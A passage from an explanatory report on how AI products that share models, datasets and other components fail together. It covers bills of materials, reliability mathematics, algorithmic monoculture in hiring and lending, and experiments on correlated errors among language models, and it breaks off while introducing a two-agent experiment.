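The collection is a reference model, not an inventory of a real product. A small product might need only a few of the projects, while a large one might use many others. The count also omits some of the 48 projects' dependencies, because Cesarano and Monperrus recorded only direct dependencies for components written in C and C++ and excluded software that loads only when the system runs, such as graphics drivers. The figure of 11,508 is a useful indication of scale, but not an estimate for a typical AI product.

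Package managers do not record some of the links that matter most in AI products, so they would not report a conflict when a change breaks one. For example, a document search may use an "embedding" model to convert each document into a list of numbers. If an engineer replaces that model without converting the documents again, the search keeps running but returns worse results. A written instruction may also work only if the model replies in a particular format.

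In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. Its report recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could automate the withdrawal, because no software linked the dataset to the models derived from it.

### Bills of materials for software and AI

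A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. An AI bill of materials also lists models and datasets. The maker usually knows much more about the product's contents than an outside researcher who relies on press releases.

The latest general guidance is CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency published in July with 17 partner organisations. It sets out 17 data fields, nine of which describe the list itself, including its author, date and version. The other eight describe each component: its name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash value and hash algorithm. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Identical files have identical hashes if the same algorithm is used, so an investigator can recognise the same file in two products even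 if the vendors gave it different names.

The guidance says that a list should cover both direct and indirect dependencies, and that each new release should have its own list. The guidance is not legally binding, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software bill of materials in their technical documentation.

CISA's guidance allows component lists to omit files that are not code. A compliant list could therefore leave out the data file that a bot-scoring model rereads every few minutes, even though a bad version of that file could disrupt every website the model protects.

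Two months earlier, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published AI-specific guidance that proposed 50 elements in seven groups, to be used in addition to the general ones. The elements are voluntary. In its notice of the guidance, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI says it expects them to change as the technology does.

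| Group | Number of elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | 10 | Author, date, digital signature |
| The whole system | 9 | Components, flow of data, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Version, producer, hash, description |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, content, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and hardware |
| Security | 4 | Controls, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Resistance to attack, time in service |

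The most useful elements for tracing a fault are the model's identifier, hash and description. The description should name any earlier model it came from, and can also include known weaknesses. But the list has no separate element for how often the model is wrong at its task or how many people the product serves, so even a complete list would lack two of the figures investigators need to estimate the number of errors.

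### How complete the lists are

Two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are widely used for these lists. CISA's guidance applies to both, although the two formats may use different names for the same field. Both have begun to add information specific to AI.

A CycloneDX list for a model starts with fields that identify the document, such as "bomFormat", "specVersion" and "serialNumber". It then describes the component in fields such as "name", "version", "licenses" and "purl", a standard address format for software packages. The list also includes information from the model card, the document in which developers describe a model's purpose, training data and limitations. It ends with links to source code, research papers and download pages.

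Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, tested how much of this information public model pages contain. They selected 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and ran an open-source tool that turns a model's page into a CycloneDX list. The tool also scores each list's completeness from 0 to 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

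| Information | Share of lists that contained it |
|---|---|
| Name, type and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a source-code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |

The average score of 54 makes the lists look more informative than they are, because every list earned full marks for the basic fields that make the file valid. Even the worst scored 46.6. Nearly all the lists had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than placeholder text, so a buyer would learn almost nothing by checking only that the field was filled.

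The tool may also have missed information that was on the pages. Seven of the model-card fields, including intended use and performance metrics, were empty in all 97,940 lists. At least some developers probably described what their models were for, so it is more likely that the tool did not extract those fields. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its method may affect which fields appear. Developers' documentation habits also seem to matter. Among models whose pages cited a paper and named a dataset, 49% of lists included technical limitations, compared with 7% among models whose pages did neither.

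The study measured lists that researchers generated from model pages, not lists that vendors supplied with finished products. A vendor's list might be better, because the vendor knows what it installed, or worse, because the vendor has more to hide from competitors.

### What a hosted model leaves unknown

If an online shop sorts customer emails with a hosted language model, its bill of materials can include the provider, the model, the dated version and the address to which the shop sends messages. It can't include the model's hash, because the shop has never had the file. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells authors to mark the hash "unknown" in such cases. The shop also can't list the provider's own suppliers, or the filters and hidden instructions that the provider places around the model, unless the provider discloses them.

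CISA asks authors to distinguish between information they do not know and information they are withholding. The distinction works well when the author made the component. In the shop's case, the provider knows the missing facts but keeps them private, so the shop truthfully reports them as unknown. A reader of the list cannot tell whether anyone knows them.

Without a hash, investigators have to match hosted models by name. Two shops that list the same dated version are probably using the same model, although outsiders usually can't confirm it. A shared alias is weaker evidence, because it may have pointed to different models when the two lists were made.

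CISA warns that cloud services can change so often that issuing a new list for every update could overwhelm both the provider and the customer. One solution it mentions is to let customers fetch a snapshot of the list automatically whenever they need one.

A customer with an accurate record of an earlier version of its system may still be unable to restore it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a customer can go back to its own earlier instructions and filters but cannot bring back a model that the provider has stopped serving. With ordinary software, engineers can rebuild an old system if they keep a copy of every package and a "lockfile", which records the exact versions. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend contracts that bind providers to particular versions, backed by a cryptographic record of what the provider served.

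Downloaded models avoid many of these problems because the product's maker has the file and can calculate its hash. But comparing hashes finds only exact copies. Developers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it runs faster or fits on a smaller device. The compressed file has a different hash but may share most of the original's weaknesses. An investigator would have to rely on the description of the model's ancestry to connect the two.

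### Turning lists into a map

A bill of materials lists the components in one product, but after a component fails, investigators need a list of the products that contain it. An organisation that holds bills of materials for all its software can search them for the faulty component, and CISA expects this to shorten the organisation's response considerably. To search across a whole industry, someone would have to collect lists from many vendors and make sure the vendors all identify the same component in the same way.

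Vendors have reasons to resist disclosing a model's origins. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that the details may be trade secrets and that revealing them could expose a company to legal claims. They also argue that the AI bills of materials proposed so far describe individual components without connecting them across organisations. One solution they suggest is for suppliers to issue signed statements that confirm particular facts about a component's ancestry without revealing the rest. They expect that regulation or contracts may have to make some disclosures compulsory.

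A regulator could start with a few firms instead of mapping an entire industry. In UK finance, for example, it could collect bills of materials from the ten firms that reported the most AI systems and search them for repeated hashes and model names. This could identify components shared across a large part of the reported systems. The regulator would also need to ask each firm whether the firm could keep working without those components, since a bill of materials does not record whether a substitute is ready.

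## Mathematical models of shared failure

Investigators who know that a hundred products contain the same component can work out how the sharing changes the pattern of failures. The mathematics is fairly simple for breakdowns, but it is harder and more disputed when the component ranks or rejects job applicants, because the result also depends on how many jobs there are and what other employers do.

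### Rarer but larger failures

Suppose n products each have probability p of failing on a given day. If each product counts as 1 when it fails and 0 when it works, the number of failures is the sum over all the products. The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, so the average number of failures is np, whether or not the products have anything in common.

The variance, which measures how widely the daily number spreads around its average, does depend on what they have in common. Each product contributes p(1 − p). Each pair contributes twice its covariance, which is ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the correlation between the two products' failures. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the total variance is:

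np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The table applies this to 100 products that each fail on 1% of days. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Correlation (ρ) | Average failures a day | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 9.9 |

If the products fail independently, at least one fails on 63% of days (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), but more than five fail on the same day only about once in five years. If ρ is 1, all 100 products fail on 1% of days and none fail on the rest. Replacing separate components with an equally reliable shared one therefore leaves the average number of failures unchanged but concentrates them on fewer days.

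Failures that happen together are worse than the same number spread out only if harm grows faster than the number of failures. If every failure costs £1,000, the average cost is £1,000 a day in every row of the table. But suppose the products are dictation systems in 100 clinics, and a typing agency can cover five clinics at a time. If the systems fail independently, the agency can cover every affected clinic on all but one day in five years, whereas if the clinics share one system, 95 of them have no cover on three or four days a year.

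Adding more products does not average out the failures they share. If each product has a 1% chance of failing on any day and they fail independently, the share that fail on a given day settles towards 1% as the number of products grows. If the correlation between their failures is only 0.1, the standard deviation of that share never falls below about three percentage points, however many products there are.

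### Backup units with a shared weakness

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate how often a backup fails along with the equipment it backs up. One of their simplest tools is the beta-factor model, which splits a unit's failures into those that affect it alone and those that take out every unit in its group. A handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), gives the formula:

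Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

Here Q is the total probability that a unit fails, and β is the fraction of that probability that comes from common causes.

Suppose a bank runs its fraud screening on two servers and needs only one of them. Each server fails on 1% of days, and β is 0.1. Each then has a 0.9% chance of failing for its own reasons, and there is a 0.1% chance of an event that stops both. The probability that the bank loses both servers is approximately:

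0.009² + 0.001 = 0.001081

Both servers fail together about one day in 925. A single server fails one day in 100, so the second is well worth having, but a bank that assumed independence would have expected to lose both only one day in 10,000. If its engineers made each server ten times less likely to fail for its own reasons, both would still fail about one day in 1,000. Halving the frequency of failures from common causes would help much more, reducing the rate to about one day in 1,700. The correlation ρ between the two servers' failures is also about 0.1, because β and ρ are nearly equal when failures are rare.

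The beta-factor model is crude for larger groups because it cannot represent a fault that stops two units out of three. The NRC's plant models instead use "alpha factors", which are separate probabilities that a failure involves exactly one unit, exactly two, and so on. Analysts estimate them by counting past events. If 100 failures in groups of three consisted of 90 single failures, seven double and three triple, the factors would be 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A new AI component has no such record, so analysts may only be able to make a rough guess at β.

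Variety in equipment can also give less protection than it appears to. According to the handbook, equipment from different manufacturers can share a design. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, packing failed in both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps, which had similar parts around the shaft.

### Separate versions that fail on the same inputs

Copying a program onto a second computer does not protect against mistakes in the program. Engineers therefore had separate teams write programs to the same specification, hoping the teams would make different mistakes. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why such programs can fail together even if the teams never communicate.

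Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input x. If two teams work independently, the probability that both programs fail on that input is θ(x)². The probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so:

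probability that both fail = p² + variance of θ(x)

where p is the average failure rate of one program.

Two text readers built by different firms can fail together more often than chance would predict, even if neither firm has copied anything from the other. In a simple example, 10% of documents have coffee stains, and each reader misreads 10% of the stained documents and none of the clean ones. Each reader therefore misreads 1% of all documents. If their errors were independent across all documents, both would misread the same document 0.01% of the time. If their errors are independent only among the stained documents, both misread the same document 0.1% of the time (10% × 10% × 10%), which is ten times as often.

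The two programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, and a low error rate is not evidence that inputs are equally hard. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which one program fails on 0.58% of inputs and two programs both fail on 0.37%. If the failures were independent, both would fail on only about 0.003%. The second program handles correctly only about a third of the inputs on which the first fails.

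Engineers can add more versions and take a majority vote, but they need many more versions when some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that each fail on one input in 5,000. An engineer who assumed the programs fail independently would commission five versions to get the voting system below one failure in a billion. The system would need 17 under the spread of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable. Voting makes failure more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 60% of programs fail on an input, a vote among three gives the wrong answer about 65% of the time.

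The same reasoning applies when one AI model checks another's work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that models from two vendors may have learned from overlapping public data, so the checker may tend to miss the kinds of flaws the first model tends to make. Experiments are needed to measure how much their failures overlap. One such experiment, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), found 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 predicted if failures were independent.

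A firm that buys from two suppliers protects itself against problems that affect only one of them, such as a server outage or a bad update. It is still exposed to failures caused by inputs that are hard for both suppliers' systems, training data that both used, or upstream components that both bought.

A buyer can reduce joint failures further by choosing suppliers that work in deliberately different ways. Littlewood and colleagues describe a later model, by Littlewood and Miller, that gives each method its own difficulty function. The probability that both programs fail is then the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of the two functions. If one text reader has trouble only with stains and the other only with handwriting, the covariance can be negative, and the two fail together less often than independent readers would. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming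 a negative covariance in a real application. A buyer would have to test both readers on the same documents and count the joint errors.

### How a more accurate ranking can lead to worse hires

The models so far assume that the shared component is no more accurate than its alternatives. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found that a group of firms can end up worse off by sharing a component even when it is more accurate and nothing breaks.

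In their main model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Both would agree on how good each candidate was if they could see it, but they have only imperfect rankings. Hiring proceeds as follows:

1. Each firm chooses between a private ranking by its own staff and an algorithm's ranking. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same list.
2. Chance decides which firm hires first.
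3. That firm hires the top candidate on its list.
4. The other firm hires the highest candidate on its own list who is still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. One of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use is the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for private rankings and 2.2 for the shared one. A private ranking then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60% of the time. Working through all the possible rankings gives these average values:

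| Rankings used | First hire | Second hire | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both private | 71.4 | 52.7 | 62.1 |
| Both shared | 73.9 | 50.0 | 61.9 |

A firm whose rival uses a private ranking averages 64.1 if it adopts the shared ranking and 62.1 if it stays private. If the rival uses the shared ranking, the firm averages 61.9 by adopting it too and 61.4 by staying private. Adopting is better in both cases, so both firms adopt and average 61.9 each, less than the 62.1 each would have averaged if neither had adopted.

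The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms use the shared list, the second gets the runner-up. If the list mistakenly puts the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person. A separate ranking gives the second firm another chance to find someone the first overlooked. In this example, sharing makes the first hire better by 2.5 and the second worse by 2.7.

The general proof needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. This makes an independent ranking attractive to the firm that hires second. The second condition is that this firm does better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind.

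If a shared ranking starts out no more accurate than the private ones and gradually improves, at some point a firm whose rival uses it becomes indifferent between adopting it and staying private. At that point, adopting gives the firm the same payoff as staying private against a rival with the more accurate shared ranking. By the second condition, the firm would get more by staying private against a rival with a less accurate private ranking, so it would be better off if neither firm adopted. A slight further improvement in the shared ranking makes both firms strictly prefer to adopt it, but still leaves them worse off than if neither had.

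The loss is small in all the examples with realistic-looking numbers. It is 0.2% in the table above, and Kleinberg and Raghavan report about 4% in a case with two firms and an average of 0.551 instead of 0.552 in a case with three firms. The range of accuracies that produces a loss can also be narrow. In the three-candidate example, the factor for the shared ranking has to lie between about 2.14 and 2.22. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the shared ranking prefers its own, and above it the shared ranking is accurate enough to make both firms better off.

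The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under Plackett-Luce, another standard model, an independent ranking has no advantage over a shared one of the same accuracy, so firms lose nothing by using the more accurate list. With 15 candidates and Laplacian noise in the rankings, a shared ranking can do better than an equally accurate independent one. An employer would need data on its own ranking errors to know which case applied.

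Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss could be. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that self-interested firms always achieve at least half the total value they would get from the best possible choice of rankings. The proof compares the firms' actual hires with their hires under that best choice. If at least half of the best-case value comes from people whom earlier firms hire anyway, the firms already have half. Otherwise, more than half comes from people who are still available when each firm's turn comes, and a firm could on average do at least that well by switching rankings. No firm gains by switching in equilibrium, so the firms must already be getting that much.

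The guarantee holds for any number of firms, and no better general guarantee is possible. It requires that no hire has negative value and, roughly, that rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The first requirement excludes some of the worst cases, because if bad hires can cost more than they bring in, sharing can turn a total gain into a total loss in the original model.

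### Markets with many employers

In the two-firm model, applicants take whatever job they get. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) instead models a market with many firms, where applicants have preferences of their own. Each firm sees an estimate of an applicant's value, which is the true value plus random error, and makes an offer if the estimate is above the firm's cutoff. Applicants accept the offer they like best, and the cutoffs settle at the levels where the firms fill all their jobs. Firms that share an algorithm all see the same estimate of an applicant, while firms that evaluate applicants separately each see an estimate with its own random error.

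Employers do much better with separate evaluations than with a shared algorithm. As the number of firms grows, they come close to hiring only the strongest applicants, even if each firm's judgement is poor. An applicant needs only one estimate above the cutoff, so the highest estimate decides the outcome. With 25 firms, nearly every applicant gets an overestimate from at least one. The largest overestimate is about the same size for each applicant, so differences between the highest estimates mostly reflect real differences in ability. This works if very large errors are rare enough, as they are when errors follow a bell curve. A shared algorithm makes one error per applicant, and adding firms doesn't correct it.

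Applicants may prefer the shared algorithm. The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go without one whether firms share an algorithm or evaluate separately. Firms that evaluate separately have to set a higher cutoff, because each applicant has many chances to pass it. With a shared score, anyone who passes one cutoff passes them all and can take their favourite job. For some strong applicants, sharing increases the chance of getting their first choice but also the risk of getting no job.

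People who apply widely also benefit from separate evaluations. Under a shared algorithm, a second application gets the same score as the first, so it doesn't improve the chance of getting a job. Peng and Garg note that US college applicants who submitted 15 or more applications through the Common App were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. If poorer applicants can afford fewer applications, separate evaluations put them at a disadvantage that a shared score would remove.

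Their model assumes that all applicants face the same kind of error and does not address the spread of racial or other bias. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) fills part of this gap. It finds that applicants do better overall when rankings are more correlated, but that inequality can rise if rankings are more correlated for one group than for another. These results also hold for small numbers of decision-makers.

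Most of these models also assume that the algorithms' choices don't change their environment. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which prices, capacities and ratings responded to the AI agents' choices. The agents initially agreed to the extreme degree that the simpler models predict, but whether they kept agreeing depended on the market's institutions, not on which AI models they used.

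### When the number of places is not fixed

The finding that sharing leaves the number of rejected people unchanged holds for jobs and college places, which are limited, but not for bank accounts, since a bank can open one for every customer who passes its identity check. Suppose 100,000 genuine customers each apply to ten banks, and each bank's checker wrongly rejects 2% of them. The banks make 20,000 wrong rejections on average, whether or not they share a checker. If their errors are independent, about 18,300 people get at least one rejection, and almost nobody gets ten. If all the banks use the same checker and it treats each person the same way every time, all ten reject the same 2,000 people, who cannot open an account at any of them.

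Systemic rejection occurs when every decision-maker a person approaches turns them down. The arithmetic is the same as for the clinics' breakdowns, with one person's ten applications in place of the 100 products. When the decision-makers share a system, the average number of errors stays the same, but they fall on fewer people. A customer rejected by one bank can easily go to another, so concentrated errors probably do more harm than scattered ones.

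In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan defend the use of shared algorithms against the charge that it excludes people, but they concentrate on hiring. Raghavan was also an author of the 2021 model. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another that uses the same ranking, because the first firm's runner-up is the second firm's top remaining candidate. They accept that if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would get jobs under separate algorithms, but they object that this assumes extra jobs. The equivalent assumption for bank accounts, that banks can open more of them, is reasonable.

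Hedden and Raghavan also examine whether sharing a hiring algorithm makes it more likely that a whole racial or other social group will go without jobs. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, a shared algorithm is certain to exclude one, while separate algorithms with different biases might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but separate ones still could through an unlucky combination of rankings. Hedden and Raghavan regard neither assumption as clearly more realistic, so the models alone do not show whether sharing raises the risk.

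### Testing one component thoroughly

How much more reliable a shared component must be to make sharing worthwhile depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, any improvement is enough. The 100 clinics need a much larger improvement. If they use independent systems that each fail on 1% of days, more than five clinics fail together on about 0.05% of days. To match that, a shared system could fail on no more than about 0.05% of days, making it about 19 times as reliable as the systems it replaced.

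Firms that share a component could pool their tests to support a stronger claim about its reliability. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a tester needs about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, and about 46,000 for once in 10,000. If 100 firms each ran 4,600 successful trials on their own components, each could support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 uses. If they all tested one shared component instead, the same 460,000 successful trials could support a claim of at most one in 100,000.

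The trials have to resemble real use, and they count only for the version the firms tested. Littlewood and colleagues recommend the cautious course of treating a program as new after every fix, because the fix may have introduced another fault. By that standard, a traffic-scoring model that reads a new data file every few minutes never builds up much of a test record. The case for pooled testing is strongest for a component that changes rarely, such as the text reader in a scanner.

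Pooling can also make unfair decisions easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan argue that investigators can trace hiring outcomes to a single shared ranking, whereas outcomes under separate algorithms depend on how the firms' different rankings interact and which firm hires first. One correction can then apply to every employer, if someone has access to the algorithm and a reason to examine it.

### Pluralism and randomisation

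Hedden and Raghavan accept that several separate algorithms together provide more information than one. They suggest combining them all into a single ensemble that every firm uses. In principle, this can perform at least as well as the separate algorithms, and often better. They doubt that it is practical, because it is unclear whether anyone could combine rival firms' algorithms. Every firm would also depend on the same ensemble, so it would improve the rankings without removing the risk of a common breakdown.

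In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) argue for preserving several routes to the same opportunity. They build on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who calls a decision that controls access to opportunities a bottleneck. A bottleneck's severity depends on how many people and opportunities it affects (pervasiveness) and how firmly it controls access (strictness). A CV filter used by every employer in a city is highly pervasive. It is also strict if nobody can get an interview without passing it, but much less strict if a recommendation from a former manager can also secure one. Employers could therefore make the bottleneck less severe by accepting such recommendations while keeping the shared filter.

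Hedden and Raghavan quote critics who would break up the monoculture by making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a sector of hiring or lending. Such a rule might do little if the replacement algorithms learned from the same data, since algorithms from separate suppliers can still reject the same people.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of *Algorithmic Pluralism*, prefers that individual firms randomise some of their decisions. Suppose ten employers use the same ranking of the same 200 applicants, and each interviews 50. Without randomisation, the same 50 people get all 500 interviews. If each employer instead interviews the top 40 and draws the other ten at random from those ranked 41st to 90th, each person in that range has a 20% chance at each employer and an 89% chance of at least one interview (1 − 0.8¹⁰). About 85 people then get an interview instead of 50,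 with no extra interviewing. The ten people ranked 41st to 50th are worse off, averaging two interviews each instead of ten.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that an interview is often of little use to someone who doesn't get the job, and that randomisation creates no new jobs. The objection is fair if interviewers only confirm the algorithm's ranking. But if they sometimes recognise good applicants whom the algorithm underrated, randomisation can change who is hired, and employers may gain too.

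Randomisation does not protect against a breakdown. If the supplier of the ranking went offline, the employers would still need a second supplier or staff who could read the applications.

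## Experiments on whether different systems make the same errors

A backup component is useful only if it is right in some cases where the main component is wrong. To test this, researchers give several systems the same inputs and count how often they fail on the same input. They then compare that count with the number expected if the systems failed independently.

### Programs by separate authors

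The method goes back to Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, which tested 27 versions of one program. The program was for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Students at two American universities wrote the versions separately from the same specification. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before a main run of a million. A version failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

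Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of tests. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when a computer rounds its numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Students at both universities made the same mistakes and named similar parts of the problem as the hardest. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. The programs were short and all solved one problem, so the tenfold excess can't be assumed to hold for other programs.

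*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* reused the same specification in 2026 with AI agents in place of students. Writing the programs in different languages gave little protection against shared failures. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the faulty programs drew the wrong circle around three points. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all failures.

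### Shared data and shared models

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, asked whether machine-learning models that share parts also fail the same people. To measure outcome homogenization, in which different deployments give the same people the same outcome, they used a ratio:

share of people whom every model fails ÷ product of the models' failure rates

If three models each fail 10% of people and their failures are independent, all three should fail the same 0.1% of people. If all three actually fail 0.5%, the ratio of the observed rate to the expected rate is 5. A ratio of 1 means the overlap is no greater than chance.

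The experiments on shared data used records of German loans and US census data. With the census data, separate models predicted whether a person had a job, an income above a certain level and health insurance. Either all the models learned from the same sample of people, or each learned from its own sample of the same population. Sharing a sample generally raised the ratio, although the models' individual error rates hardly changed. The likely reason is that models trained on the same sample pick up the same quirks from it. The difference shrank as the samples grew, which fits this explanation because large samples of one population are much alike.

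The ratio was also higher for individuals than for racial groups. An audit that only compares groups could therefore miss people whom every model fails.

Sharing a foundation model did not consistently make models' errors overlap more. In one test, models judged whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Errors overlapped more among models trained only on the celebrity photographs than among models built on CLIP, a shared vision model, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues had expected. They suggest that CLIP's much larger training set kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs. If so, the other models shared more errors because they relied more heavily on the same small dataset.

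The overlap in errors also depended on how developers adapted the foundation model. In both the photograph test and a text test, errors overlapped most when developers left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. But in the text test, a method that left 99.92% of the model's parameters unchanged produced about as much overlap as one that could change them all, so the number of shared parameters is a poor predictor of shared errors.

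### Three measures of overlap

More recent experiments use several measures, which can rank the same systems differently. Suppose a shop tests three email sorters, A, B and C, on 1,000 emails. Each sorter must give each email one of four labels: refund, delivery, complaint or other.

| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 60 | 90 |
| Only A wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Only the other sorter wrong | 40 | 210 |
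| Both right | 860 | 690 |
| Both wrong with the same label | 45 | 45 |
| **Agreement when both are wrong** | 75% | 50% |
| **Correlation of errors** | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| **Odds ratio** | 32 | 30 |

Agreement when both are wrong measures how often two sorters give the same wrong label to an email they both mislabel. A and B mislabeled 60 of the same emails and gave 45 of them the same wrong label, so their agreement is 75%. Each email has three possible wrong labels, so two sorters picking among them at random would agree a third of the time.

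The correlation compares the share of emails that both sorters get wrong with the share expected if their errors were independent. A and B are each wrong on 10% of emails, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1%. Both are wrong on 6%. Dividing the difference, 0.05, by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 gives a correlation of 0.56. If the sorters had different error rates, p₁ and p₂, the divisor would be √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

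The odds ratio is the odds that B is wrong when A is wrong, divided by the odds that B is wrong when A is right. Here the odds are 60 to 40 and 40 to 860, so the ratio is about 32. Unlike the correlation, the odds ratio does not fall simply because one system makes many more errors than the other.

B is a better backup for A than C is, because B gets right 40 of the 100 emails that A gets wrong, while C gets right only 10. All three measures of overlap are lower for A and C than for A and B, but C is wrong so often that it is still a poor backup. A buyer should look at how many emails a backup gets right when A gets them wrong, as well as at the measures of overlap.

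Correlations between numerical errors can also mislead. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so the same outcome enters every model's error. If two people picked probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, and half the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86 even though their forecasts were unrelated. The 0.77 correlation is therefore weak evidence that the models share mistakes.

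### Wrong answers from 350 language models

The largest comparison so far, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford University and the other by Hugging Face.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
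| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance level is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options, which leaves nine wrong answers to choose from.

On the Stanford leaderboard, how often two models made the same errors depended more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure was about 74%. Being from the same company added only about 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company nearly 7 and a shared base architecture nearly 8.

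A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. Such close agreement could come from a shared component that neither company has disclosed, so measuring how often models make the same errors may help investigators find links missing from dependency maps.

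Shared errors also make grading less accurate when one model grades another, because the grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. In these tests, graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from their own provider. A firm that uses this method to estimate a component's error rate may underestimate it.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms filling the same job, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, the figure would be 75%, because all the firms would interview the same people. Using different models therefore prevented most systemic rejections,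 but far from all. Some of the remaining rejections may have been reasonable, since a few résumés could have been a bad fit for the job.

In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person. The firms made the best hires when they used the latest models from five companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. These simulations leave out much of what happens to real applicants, such as recruiters who overrule the scores.

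### Two agents on the same job

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) varied how much two AI agents had in common and measured the effect. The agents worked on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and fixed code scored the results. In the main test, the first agent handed its work to the second, and each could pass or fail its own part. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a model from the French company Mistral. The researchers varied the second agent's model and ran 6,000 tasks for each version.

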